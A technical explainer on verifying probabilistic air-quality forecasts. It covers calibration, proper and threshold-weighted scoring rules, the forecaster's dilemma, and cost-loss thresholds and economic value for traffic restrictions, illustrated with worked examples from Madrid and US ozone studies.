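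Conformal prediction corrects intervals instead, without assuming a curve. In the simplest version, the forecaster finds the error size that 90% of past forecasts stayed within, then makes each new interval extend that far above and below the forecast. If past and future days are interchangeable, the intervals will contain the measurement at least 90% of the time on average.

In *CAFE-AQI*, Islam, Jany and colleagues (2026) used this method to forecast the next day's highest air quality index in Bangladesh. They calibrated the intervals on data from 2024 and tested them on data from 2025. The basic intervals covered 88.6% of values, and a version with wider intervals on high-risk days covered 92.1%. But coverage was lowest, at 86.8%, in the category just below the warning level, where a small error can determine whether a warning is issued.

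Seasons and falling emissions mean that past and future days aren't really interchangeable, so some methods keep adjusting their intervals. Asch and colleagues used one that widens the next 90% interval by nine units after each miss and narrows it by one after each success. In the long run, this brings coverage to 90% whatever the distribution. For their weather models, coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days, with almost no change in CRPS. But the guarantee applies to all days together, and Asch and colleagues point out that it does not hold for extremes. After a clean summer, the intervals may be too narrow for the first calm week of winter.

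Even perfect coverage doesn't ensure a correct exceedance probability. If tomorrow's 90% interval runs from 80 to 220 µg/m³, the coverage guarantee limits how often measurements fall outside such intervals, but not where they fall inside, so the chance of exceeding 180 could be 2% or 60%. If the interval ended exactly at 180, the chance of exceeding it could still be anywhere from 0 to 10%, because the misses could be split in any way between values above the interval and values below it.

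Islam and colleagues estimated the exceedance probability with a separate classifier and weighted its training data so that days with unhealthy air counted as much in total as days without it. This helps a classifier detect rare events but inflates its probabilities. In a city with peaks on 3% of days, this weighting would turn a true chance of 10% into a forecast of about 78%. The effect is much smaller in Bangladesh, where the published scores imply unhealthy air on about 38% of days. A system trained this way for Madrid would need recalibration before an official could use its probabilities.

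Some newer conformal methods do cover exceedance probabilities. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, combine conformal prediction with isotonic regression to produce a band of distributions that must contain a calibrated one. The official would see a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 25%, which widens when the record has few similar days. The range fairly reflects what anyone can know about a rare peak, but an authority that acts at 10% can't decide what to do from a range that includes 10%. The guarantee again requires interchangeable days, and the method's real-world tests were on temperatures and hospital stays, not pollution.

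Whichever method the forecaster chooses, it should correct the probability of the event that triggers the restriction. In Madrid, this means correcting the probability for each zone rather than each station.

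## Scoring the whole distribution without losing sight of the peaks

Calibration checks show where a system's probabilities are wrong, but an evaluator choosing between two systems also needs a single number for each. A score provides this number by comparing each forecast with the measurement and averaging the results. Some scores reward forecasters for misstating the probabilities they believe, and even a score that doesn't can favour a system that forecasts peaks poorly.

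### Proper scores

A score is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The scores below all measure error, so lower is better.

One tempting but improper score is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a peak as 1 and no peak as 0. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a peak is 30%. Stating 30% gives a score of 0.7 if the peak comes and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Stating 0% gives 1 if the peak comes and 0 if it doesn't, so the forecaster can lower the expected score, and so improve it, to 0.30 by hiding the risk.

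Squaring the difference removes this incentive. A forecast of 30% then has an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Proper scores also matter for computer models, because a developer who used the absolute difference to choose between versions of a model would favour one that gave 0% whenever the real chance was below half.

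### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS

The squared difference is called the *Brier score*. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for a peak and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (p − o)²

When peaks are rare, even useless forecasts have Brier scores close to zero. In the earlier example of a city with 30 peaks in 1,000 days, forecasting 3% every day scores 0.029. The calibrated system that forecasts 25% on 100 days and about 0.6% on the others is far more useful, but its score of 0.024 looks hardly any better. The evaluator should therefore report a *skill score*, the percentage by which the system reduces the score of a reference forecast. With the constant 3% forecast as the reference, the system's skill score is about 18%.

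The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the observed outcome)

When a peak occurs that the forecast gave almost no probability, the logarithmic score penalizes the forecast much more than the Brier score does. To score a whole distribution, the logarithmic score uses the forecast density at the measured concentration instead of the probability of the observed outcome.

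| Forecast before a peak that occurred | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

A single peak after a forecast of 0% makes the average logarithmic score infinite, and small ensembles often produce forecasts of 0%. An authority that acts at 10% would do nothing at either 1% or 0.1%, so the Brier score usually suits its decision better. The logarithmic score is still useful for finding forecasts that were far too confident.

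Both scores, when applied to a yes/no event, deal with only one threshold. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) covers all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the concentration will be z or lower, and y is the measurement. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the measurement is z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is thus the Brier score for threshold z, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold.

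Suppose an ensemble has three members, at 120, 150 and 200 µg/m³, and the station measures 170.

| Thresholds (µg/m³) | Forecast chance of passing | Did the measurement pass? | Brier score | Width × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 150 | 67% | Yes | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| 150 to 170 | 33% | Yes | 0.44 | 8.9 |
| 170 to 200 | 33% | No | 0.11 | 3.3 |

Thresholds below 120 and above 200 add nothing, because the forecast is certain and correct about them. The total is 15.6 µg/m³. The same number comes from taking the members' average distance from the measurement (33.3) and subtracting half the average distance between members (17.8). This formula puts small ensembles at a disadvantage, so comparisons between ensembles of different sizes should use the corrected version, the fair CRPS.

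### How a good average can hide bad peaks

The mean CRPS gives every hour the same weight, and almost all hours are ordinary. Suppose a test covers 1,000 hours, three of them peaks. If model A's CRPS is 0.5 µg/m³ lower than model B's in each ordinary hour and 100 µg/m³ higher in each peak hour, model A still has the lower, and therefore better, mean CRPS by about 0.2 µg/m³.

| | Model A | Model B |
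|---|---|---|
| CRPS in each of 997 ordinary hours | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| CRPS in each of 3 peak hours | 120 | 20 |
| Mean CRPS | 4.85 | 5.05 |

Model A gains a total of 498.5 over model B on the ordinary hours and loses only 300 on the peaks, so it has the better mean score. It would still have the better mean score if it were 166 µg/m³ worse on every peak. But an authority that uses the forecasts to restrict traffic should prefer model B.

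In Madrid, Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte found that one model detected nine times as many peaks as another with the same mean CRPS. Rain forecasters have a similar problem with radar images, which usually show mostly dry areas. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) explains that the ordinary CRPS mostly reflects differences between signals far too weak to indicate rain.

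### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the days on which a peak occurred gives a perfect score to a forecaster who always predicts one. In the city with 30 peaks in 1,000 days, a forecast of 100% every day would score perfectly, while the calibrated system would be penalised for every peak to which it gave a lower probability.

| | Brier score, all days | Brier score, peak days only |
|---|---|---|
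| Calibrated system | 0.024 | 0.63 |
| 100% every day | 0.97 | 0 |

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. People tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, which makes always predicting disaster the best strategy. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. A city that reviews its pollution forecasts only after missed peaks gives its forecasters a similar reason to exaggerate.

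A proper score stops being proper if the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. Scoring only the peaks has the same effect on rankings as a weight of 1 for peaks and 0 for everything else. Forecasters can then get the best expected score by removing everything below the threshold from their real distribution and scaling the rest up to 100%. A forecaster who really expects a median of 130 µg/m³ and an 18% chance of passing 180 µg/m³ would therefore get the best expected score by stating a 100% chance.

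Lerch and colleagues also tested three forecasts in a simulation where a third of the variation in the outcomes was predictable and the rest was chance. The perfect forecast used all the predictable information, the climatology forecast used none of it, and the "extremist" forecast shifted the perfect forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
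|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Climatology | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall but looks best on the extremes. This effect disappears when most of the variation is predictable, so it is likely to be more serious for pollution forecasts made a day or more ahead, which restrictions depend on.

Real data can give equally strange results. When Lerch and colleagues scored forecasts of US inflation only on quarters when inflation was high, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

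Some recent air quality studies still select cases by outcome. *AirMPA* (2026), which presents a global pollution model, reports the error at grid points where pollution was in the top tenth. *OmniPMNet* (2026) does the same for the tenth of station-hours with the highest PM10. Both also report errors over all cases, which would expose an extremist forecast, and *AirMPA* includes a measure that counts false alarms. But a smaller upward bias could still be mistaken for skill at forecasting peaks. In the simulation above, adding 0.5 standard deviations to the perfect forecast would cut its root-mean-square error on the highest 5% of outcomes by about 30%, but raise its error over all outcomes by only 17%.

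### Weighting thresholds instead of days

The accepted solution is to keep every day in the test and give more weight to the high thresholds. Matheson and Winkler suggested such a weight in 1976, according to scoringrules' *Weighted scoring rules*, the documentation of a software package. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, developed it into a method for comparing forecasts. The score is now called the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

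twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

For a 180 µg/m³ rule, the weight w(z) is 1 when z is above 180 and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z, not on the measurement y, so the score remains proper.

To compute it for an ensemble, the evaluator raises every member and measurement below 180 to 180, then calculates the ordinary CRPS. The earlier ensemble of 120, 150 and 200 becomes 180, 180 and 200, and the measurement of 170 becomes 180. The score is 2.2 µg/m³, a penalty for the one member that predicted a peak when none occurred.

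The weighted score reverses the ranking of models A and B. Suppose that the station measured 250 µg/m³ in each peak hour, and that model A forecast 130 and model B forecast 230, both with complete certainty. The score treats any value below 180 as 180, so A's error is 70 and B's is 20. If neither model gave any chance of passing 180 in the ordinary hours, those hours add nothing, and the mean twCRPS is 0.21 for A and 0.06 for B. A model that always forecast 250 would score zero on the peaks but 70 in every other hour. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist forecast likewise had the worst weighted score, 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecast.

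The weight can rise gradually along a cumulative normal curve instead of jumping from 0 to 1, for example from 0.16 at 160 µg/m³ to 0.5 at 180 and 0.84 at 200. Concentrations just below the threshold then count a little, which gives the evaluator more data but makes the score less specific to the official rule. The evaluator should choose the weight before seeing any results.

Madrid's rule involves several stations and hours, so it needs one more step. For each pair of stations in a zone and each pair of consecutive hours, the evaluator can take the lowest of the four concentrations. The highest of these values over the day is the highest threshold at which the two-station rule would be met. If two stations measure 190 and 200 in one hour and 185 and 210 in the next, the value is 185, so they have passed the pre-warning level. The evaluator can calculate this daily value for the measurements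 and for every simulated version of the day, then score the forecast with the CRPS and twCRPS.

Another weighted score, the *outcome-weighted CRPS*, is less suitable. It compares the measurement only with the part of the forecast above the threshold, and is zero on days without a peak. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) points out that it ignores the forecast chance of passing the threshold. A system that gave a 1% chance of a peak would score the same as one that gave a 50% chance, provided both forecast the same distribution of pollution levels if a peak occurred.

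### Forecasts that give a single value

The CRPS can make a probabilistic system look better than it is when the other forecast is a single value, as in Foehn's comparisons with the CAMS forecast and with climatology. For forecasts a week ahead at the stations, Kheder and colleagues report a CRPS of 5.3 µg/m³ for Foehn and 9.7 for climatology. At the same lead time, Foehn's root-mean-square error over all land was only 3% lower than climatology's. The figures come from different data, but much of the gap in CRPS is probably due to treating climatology as a single value with no uncertainty.

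Weather researchers have developed a fairer comparison, the *potential CRPS*, which *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses to compare models. It has three steps:

1. Collect a model's past forecasts and the measurements that followed.
2. Use isotonic regression to turn each single value into a distribution.
3. Calculate the average CRPS of these distributions.

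*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds a threshold weight so that the score reflects how informative the forecasts are about extremes. This score measures what a model could achieve after recalibration, not the quality of the forecasts as issued. With only a few peaks, the recalibration regression can overfit them and make a model look too good.

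Foehn beat the CAMS forecast on the CRPS, but beyond one day ahead it did not beat CAMS at detecting the stations' own extremes. A threshold-weighted score, which Kheder and colleagues don't include among their metrics, could help resolve these conflicting results by showing whether Foehn's full ensemble gives useful probabilities of extremes even when its average misses them.

Threshold weighting is better established in weather forecasting. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI model with a physical one, and calls the twCRPS the most widely used score of its kind. The paper also cites evidence that training a model on threshold-weighted scores can improve its forecasts of extremes. Foehn's developers could try this in the final stage of training, which currently uses the ordinary CRPS.

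### The price in statistical noise

A threshold-weighted score depends on very few hours. In the example, the whole difference between models A and B comes from three hours. If those hours fell on one evening and the six-week test were bootstrapped in one-week blocks, about a third of the resamples would leave out that evening and give both models a score of zero.

The score can even rank the wrong forecast first if the test data contain no peaks. Any probability above the threshold then makes a model's score worse, so the model that gives peaks the lowest chance scores best. No station in Madrid reached 200 µg/m³ in 2025, so in a test on that year's data with that threshold, a model that could never predict such a peak would get a perfect score.

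Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with samples of 100 simulated outcomes. The real distribution had a heavy tail, so very high values were relatively common. One forecast was an equal mixture of the real distribution and a normal one, and the other was normal. The mixture was the better forecast, but as the threshold rose, tests using the twCRPS came out in favour of it less often and in favour of the normal forecast more often. Weighted scores did better when the real distribution was normal, but partly because they tend to favour lighter tails anyway.

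They therefore conclude that weighted scores generally offer little advantage in statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference. Theory partly explains this, because if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful possible test is very similar to comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores. But real pollution forecasts are never exactly right, and the working paper *localizing strictly proper scoring rules* reports better power for a family of weighted scores that keeps more of the information in the region of interest.

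The main reason to use the twCRPS in pollution forecasting is that it measures what the authority cares about. Evaluators who use it should report an uncertainty interval for the difference in score between forecasting systems, and the number of separate pollution episodes used to estimate that difference.

### What no average score can settle

More data would reduce the noise but leave some questions about the tail unanswered. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that, under some technical conditions, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score even if their tails are completely different. This is true of every proper score, weighted or not.

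The proof mixes the true distribution with a small share of another that has a heavier tail. However small the share, the heavier tail dominates at very high concentrations. But as the share shrinks, the expected score of the mixture must approach that of the true distribution. A forecast can therefore have almost the same expected score as the true distribution even though its far tail is wrong.

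For example, suppose that NO2 at a station can never exceed 300 µg/m³. A forecast that is otherwise correct but gives a 0.1% chance to a value of 600 µg/m³ doubles the predicted maximum. Yet its expected CRPS is worse by less than 0.001 µg/m³, which is too small a difference for any realistic test to detect.

The result concerns properties such as the highest possible concentration and the rate at which probabilities shrink in the far tail. An evaluator can still test the forecast chance of passing 180 µg/m³, because the Brier score is strictly proper for that probability. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that people often study the far tail only to estimate something less extreme, such as a high percentile, which scores can assess better.

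Forecast probabilities become harder to evaluate the further the concentrations are from those already measured. Two systems could score almost equally at 180 µg/m³ but give very different probabilities of reaching Madrid's alert level of 400 µg/m³, and the past record would give little reason to prefer either. The evaluator can check whether the measured peaks were as severe as forecast, but should tell the authority that probabilities above the highest measured peak depend on the forecaster's choice of curve or physical model.

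### A recommended set of scores

| Score | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brier skill score for the official event | How good the probabilities behind restrictions are | Ignores how far a peak passes the threshold |
| twCRPS above the official threshold | How well the system forecasts both the chance and the size of peaks | Depends on few episodes |
| Mean CRPS | How good the forecasts are overall | Can hide failure at peaks |
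| Logarithmic score for the official event | Whether the system nearly ruled out peaks that occurred | Infinite after a single wrong 0% |

The evaluator should calculate all four scores for every day of the test, compare them with those of probabilistic versions of persistence and climatology, and use the tail calibration checks alongside them. The choice between systems should normally be based on the Brier skill score, because it measures the quality of the probability that the official will use. The evaluator should choose the deciding score before the test, to avoid picking whichever of the four favours a preferred system.

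If one system has a clearly better mean CRPS, but the interval for the difference in twCRPS includes zero, the test shows which is better overall but not which is better at peaks. The Brier score covers errors at all probabilities, while an authority acts at a single probability threshold, which depends on its costs. Two systems with equal Brier scores can therefore differ greatly at that threshold.

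## From costs to an action threshold and a measure of value

An authority that restricts traffic above a certain probability should be able to explain why it chose that probability. It can calculate it from the cost of a restriction, the harm a peak does and the share of that harm the restriction prevents. It can use the same figures to work out how much a forecast saves the city.

### The cost-loss rule

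Let C be the cost of restricting traffic for a day, L the harm from a peak if the authority does nothing, and a the share of L that the restriction averts. If the chance of a peak is p, the expected costs are:

- With a restriction: C + p(1 − a)L
- Without one: pL

The restriction is cheaper on average if C is less than paL, so the authority should act when:

p > C / (aL)

The right-hand side is the *cost-loss ratio*, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent if a peak occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, this ratio is the best action threshold.

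Suppose a restriction costs €1 million and an unprotected peak does €10 million of harm.

| Share of the harm averted (a) | Loss prevented if a peak comes | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 million | 10% |
| 0.5 | €5 million | 20% |
| 0.2 | €2 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | €0.5 million | None |

In the last row, the city would pay €1 million to prevent €500,000 of harm, which isn't worthwhile even if a peak is certain.

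Suppose an official has a forecast of 30%. If the restriction averts all the harm, acting costs €1 million, while doing nothing costs €3 million on average. If it averts only a fifth of the harm, acting costs €1 million plus 30% of the remaining €8 million, or €3.4 million on average, so the official should do nothing.

Anders Ångström studied weather warnings in this way as early as 1922. The simplest model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss, but Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that the rule also holds for partial protection if the user divides the cost of acting by the loss that acting can prevent. Pollution forecasters need this adjustment because a driving ban removes only some of the emissions.

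Ignoring it can turn a useful forecast into a harmful one. The calibrated system in the earlier examples gave a 25% chance of a peak on 100 days out of 1,000, and those days contained 25 of the 30 peaks. A city that assumed restrictions prevent all the harm from a peak would act whenever the forecast probability was at least 10%. It would restrict traffic on all 100 days at a cost of €100 million and expect to prevent €250 million of harm. If the restrictions averted only a fifth of that harm, they would prevent €50 million, and the city would be €50 million worse off than if it had never acted.

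Richardson's general formula also allows a false alarm to cost more than a hit. If each false alarm costs an extra T in lost trust, the threshold becomes (C + T) / (aL + T). If C is €1 million, aL is €5 million and T is €0.5 million, the threshold rises from 20% to 27%.

### Several measures, several thresholds

Cities like Madrid can choose between mild and severe restrictions. Suppose a pollution peak would cause a €10 million loss. A speed limit costs €0.1 million and averts 5% of that loss, while a driving ban together with the speed limit costs €1 million and averts 20%. Compared with doing nothing, the speed limit is worthwhile when the forecast probability of a peak is above 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, and the ban with the speed limit is worthwhile above 50%. But the city could impose the speed limit alone. Adding the ban costs another €0.9 million and averts another €1.5 million of loss if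 a peak comes, so it is worthwhile only above 60%. At a forecast of 55%, the speed limit alone has the lowest expected cost, at €5.33 million, compared with €5.40 million with the ban added and €5.50 million with no measures.

Thresholds can also depend on how bad the peak will be. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, set out a method for weather warnings with several severity levels. The forecaster assigns the probability of exceeding each level to a band, with the bands divided at, for example, 10%, 40% and 70%. Each combination of severity level and probability band has a warning colour, and the service issues the most serious colour that applies.

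Taggart and Wilke insist that the forecaster use the chance of exceeding each level, not the chance of falling between two levels. Suppose a forecast gives a 9% chance that NO2 will peak at 180–200 µg/m³, 9% at 200–400 and 9% above 400. If the authority acted only when a single range had at least a 10% chance, it would do nothing, although the chance of exceeding 180 is 27%. Yet it would act on a much less worrying forecast that gave 11% to the lowest range and nothing to the others.

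Their scoring method builds on *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021). The earlier method gives each severity level its own weight but uses the same probability threshold for all of them, and Taggart and colleagues advise public warning services against varying that threshold. If a service does need different thresholds, they suggest separate warning products. Madrid could do this for its speed limit and its driving ban, since their costs differ so much.

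They also expect that early warnings will often need a higher threshold than later ones, so that the service has to retract fewer of them. A city that announced a provisional ban two days ahead could likewise set a higher threshold for that announcement.

### What a forecast saves

*Relative economic value* is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a real forecast delivers. Richardson set out the measure in 2000 for weather ensembles, and papers on AI weather models, such as *GenCast* (2023), now use it too.

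The savings are relative to what the authority would spend without a forecast. If it knows only the base rate, its best policy is to restrict traffic either every day or never, whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast, it would restrict traffic only on peak days.

Let r be the cost-loss ratio and s the base rate. The hit rate H is the share of peaks that the system forecasts, and the false alarm rate F is the share of quiet days on which it raises an alarm. In units of the preventable loss aL, the average daily costs are:

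- No forecast: min(r, s)
- Perfect forecast: rs
- Real forecast: r[Hs + F(1 − s)] + (1 − H)s

The first part of the last line is the cost of restrictions on days with hits and false alarms, and the second is the cost of misses. The harm that restrictions can't prevent is the same in all three cases, so it cancels out. The value is:

V = (min(r, s) − r[Hs + F(1 − s)] − (1 − H)s) / (min(r, s) − rs)

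A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast that saves nothing has a value of 0, and one that makes the authority's decisions worse has a negative value.

For the calibrated system above, H is 25/30, or 83%, and F is 75/970, or 7.7%. Suppose the preventable loss is €10 million per peak, and the authority acts whenever the forecast exceeds its cost-loss ratio. Over 1,000 days, its total costs in millions of euros are:

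| Cost-loss ratio | No forecast | Real forecast | Perfect forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 3% | 300 | 80 | 9 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 300 | 150 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 300 | 250 | 60 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 300 | 300 | 90 | 0 |

Plotting the value against the cost-loss ratio gives the *value curve*. It peaks at H − F where the ratio equals the base rate, here 3%, because restricting every day and never restricting then have the same expected cost, so the authority has no reason to prefer either without a forecast. The value falls at lower ratios, where restrictions cost so little that the authority could impose them every day, and at higher ratios, where never acting becomes harder to improve on.

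A yes/no forecast is worth having only if the ratio lies between the chance of a peak when the forecast is "no" and the chance when it is "yes". For this system, those chances are about 0.6% and 25%, and it has positive value at ratios between them.

The top of the curve may not apply to a given city, because it always falls at the base rate, as *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out, and the city's ratio may be far from that. A city with a ratio of 20%, for example, gets a value of 0.21 rather than the maximum of 0.76. The evaluator should also report the savings in money, because value is only a share of what a perfect forecast would save. In the table, the value is almost twice as high at a ratio of 1% as at 20%, but the savings are smaller, at €40 million against €50 million.

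A single forecast gives only one pair of H and F, while a probabilistic forecast gives a different pair for each action threshold. Together, these pairs form the ROC curve. Richardson compares the two using five-day-ahead rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The single forecast helped only users with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users and was worth more to all of them, because each could choose a suitable action threshold.

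Large ensembles matter most when events are rare and protection is cheap relative to the losses it prevents. For an event with a base rate of 1% and users with mostly low cost-loss ratios, Richardson found potential gains from ensembles of several hundred members.

### What the Brier score averages

Many evaluators don't know the cost-loss ratio, or they serve several authorities with different ones. The Brier score suits them because it averages the losses from bad decisions over all ratios between 0 and 1, giving each ratio equal weight.

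To see why, suppose many authorities use a forecast of 30%, and their ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If no peak comes, the authorities with ratios below 0.3 have acted unnecessarily, and each loses its own ratio r, in units of the preventable loss. The average loss across all authorities is 0.3² / 2 = 0.045. If a peak comes, those with ratios above 0.3 have failed to act. Each loses 1 − r, the preventable loss minus what acting would have cost, and the average across all authorities is 0.7² / 2 = 0.245. In both cases the average loss is half the Brier score.

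In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace this result to work from the 1960s. Their version of the theorem omits the factor of a half, which doesn't affect how systems rank. They also show that the logarithmic score averages the same losses but gives more weight to extreme ratios, so that a ratio of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

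The Brier skill score is therefore the share of all possible savings that this evenly spread group gains from the forecast. In Richardson's example, heavy rain fell in 2% of cases. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, but the value for the users who benefited most was about 0.6.

The calibrated pollution system has a similar gap between its Brier skill score, which is about 18%, and its value, which is 0.56 at a ratio of 10%. Three-quarters of the ratios in the Brier average are above 25%, where this system saves nothing because it never gives a probability that high.

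Equal weighting can also hide large differences between systems. Compare this system, which warns of many peaks with low confidence, with a more selective one that gives 50% on 24 days and about 1.8% on the rest. The selective system is also calibrated, so 12 of the 30 peaks fall on the 24 days. Both systems have a Brier score of 0.024. With a preventable loss of €10 million per peak, the authority's costs over 1,000 days would be:

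| Cost-loss ratio | With the broad system | With the selective system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100 million | €192 million |
| 10% | €150 million | €204 million |
| 20% | €250 million | €228 million |
| 30% | €300 million | €252 million |

The broad system is better when the ratio is below about 17%, so a city with cheap, effective restrictions should choose it. Above that ratio the selective system is better, and a city whose restrictions are expensive or weak should use it instead.

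Evaluators should therefore narrow down the ratio if they can. Flores and colleagues derive a version of the Brier score that averages losses only over a plausible range. For ratios between 5% and 20%, the broad system delivers 48% of the possible savings and the selective one 34%. Evaluators can also plot each system's average loss against the ratio and see where the lines cross. *Technical Note* (2011) calls this graph the Brier curve.

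Richardson expects low ratios to be more common than high ones. He cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Traffic restrictions could easily have higher ratios, because they may prevent only a small part of the harm.

### Evidence from air quality forecasts

Several studies have applied the cost-loss model to air pollution, mostly to ozone in the eastern United States. Pagowski and Grell (2006), in *Economic value of ensemble ozone forecasts*, combined ozone forecasts from seven models for the summer of 2004 and checked the results against measurements from more than 350 stations. The ensemble benefited decision-makers more than the individual models did, even when it was reduced to a single forecast. Using it to produce probabilities brought a similar further gain. Calibrating the probabilities helped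 only for frequent events, perhaps because one summer has too few severe events to estimate a correction.

The most accurate forecast isn't always the most valuable, as Garner and Thompson (2012) found in *The value of air quality forecasting in the mid-atlantic region* when they compared the US national air quality model, human forecasters and persistence over five ozone seasons at 40 stations.

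In *Evaluation of NAQFC model performance in forecasting surface ozone*, Garner, Thompson and colleagues (2013) compared the national model with an experimental version at six stations around Baltimore in July 2011. The experimental version had larger errors at every station and forecast about 4 parts per billion more ozone. But its higher forecasts turned some misses into hits, which made it more valuable at most stations for users with low cost-loss ratios. At Beltsville, the national model had missed no peaks, so the experimental version only added false alarms and was worth less.

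The test lasted only one month, but the mechanism is simple. Raising a point forecast has the same effect as warning at a lower concentration, which suits users who can protect themselves cheaply. A probabilistic forecast makes this adjustment unnecessary, because those users can lower their action threshold while everyone else keeps theirs.

Garner and Thompson (2013) give the most detailed example in *Ensemble statistical post-processing of the National Air Quality Forecast Capability*. They trained 100 statistical models for each of eight Baltimore stations and used the share of models that predicted ozone above the US standard as the exceedance probability. They combined the stations into one probability for the region. The system's value peaked at 0.75, for a cost-loss ratio of 0.18 and an action threshold of 44%.

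With a calibrated forecast, the threshold would have been 18%. It was higher because the system forecast too many peaks. After forecasts between 30% and 50%, peaks were not significantly more frequent than on an average day. Value is greatest when the calibrated threshold equals the base rate, so peaks must have occurred on about 18% of days, and a forecast of 44% meant a chance of roughly 18%. Garner and Thompson attribute the overforecasting to a design that favoured extremes and to some overfitting. Forecasts for individual stations were better calibrated than those for the region, so the method of combining the stations, perhaps by treating them as independent, may also have contributed.

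Australian rain forecasts had similar but smaller faults. Taggart and colleagues found that a user who should act at 25% did best by acting at 34% with the official forecast and at 16% with an automated one. These adjustments cut the user's losses by 7% and 3%, respectively.

Garner and Thompson also turn the value into money. If protection costs $18,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000, they calculate a saving of $11,070 "per event". The amount is right, but it is the saving per forecast day:

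1. Without a forecast, protecting every day costs $18,000 a day. Never protecting costs the same on average, 18% of $100,000.
2. With a perfect forecast, the user pays $18,000 on 18% of days, an average of $3,240 a day.
3. The difference is $14,760 a day, and 75% of that is $11,070.

The formula in the 2013 paper by Garner and colleagues averages over all pairs of forecasts and observations, so the $11,070 saving is per day. Dividing it by 0.18, the share of days with an ozone peak, gives a saving of $61,500 per peak. Over the 214 days of the April–October season, the total is about $2.4 million. Taking "per event" literally, as per ozone peak, would give only about $0.4 million.

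Both totals are probably too high. Garner and Thompson chose the 44% threshold on the same data they used to calculate the value, and their test appears to have used observed weather instead of weather forecasts.

The newest evidence for fine particles comes from Kheder and colleagues, who calculated the value of warnings of locally extreme days at monitoring stations. At a cost-loss ratio of one twentieth, warnings based on Foehn had more than twice the value of those based on either the CAMS forecast or Aurora. They chose Foehn's action thresholds on the 2022 test data and describe the result as a retrospective potential value.

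Choosing thresholds this way probably inflated the result only slightly, because four ensemble members allow very few thresholds. The comparison is a bigger problem. Foehn could trigger a warning when just one of its four members exceeded the limit, which suits a user with a low ratio. CAMS and Aurora each had one forecast and no similar way to trigger warnings more readily. A fairer test would trigger their warnings at a lower concentration, or convert their forecasts into probabilities first. NOAA's *ECONOMIC VALUE OF WEATHER FORECASTS* suggests that such a conversion can't fully replace an ensemble, because an ensemble also shows how reliability changes from day to day. Foehn might therefore keep a lead, but it could be much smaller.

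Four members are also too few for a user with such a low ratio, so a larger ensemble could make Foehn more valuable than these results suggest.

### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

The values for Baltimore and Foehn are *potential* values, meaning the most a user could have saved with the best threshold for the test data. An authority has to choose its threshold in advance, so it will usually save less. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this limitation. Reporting the maximum is still common, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does it for rain forecasts.

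Potential value can hide serious miscalibration, because it assumes the user can decide in hindsight to ignore a forecast that would have lost them money. In the reliability table in the calibration section, a system gave a 60% chance of a peak on 20 days, but only 3 had one. If a city with a cost-loss ratio of 40% and a preventable loss of €10 million per peak had trusted the forecasts, it would have spent €80 million on restrictions and suffered €260 million of preventable losses from the other 26 peaks. Never acting would have cost €290 million. The *realised* value is therefore −0.29, while the potential value is 0.

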